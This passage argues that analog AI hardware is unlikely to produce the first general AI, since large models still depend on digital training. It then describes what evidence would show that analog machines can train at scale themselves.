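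Large models on analog hardware will probably depend on digital training for years, which makes it hard for an analog machine to be the first general AI. A digital computer that trains a network must run the network, or a close simulation of it, throughout training, so the ability would normally appear on digital hardware first. An analog machine could avoid this only by doing the training itself, at a scale far beyond today's experiments. Convincing evidence would be a billion-parameter language model that learned from scratch on analog hardware, without a digital model of the device, and then worked on a second machine after a short recalibration.
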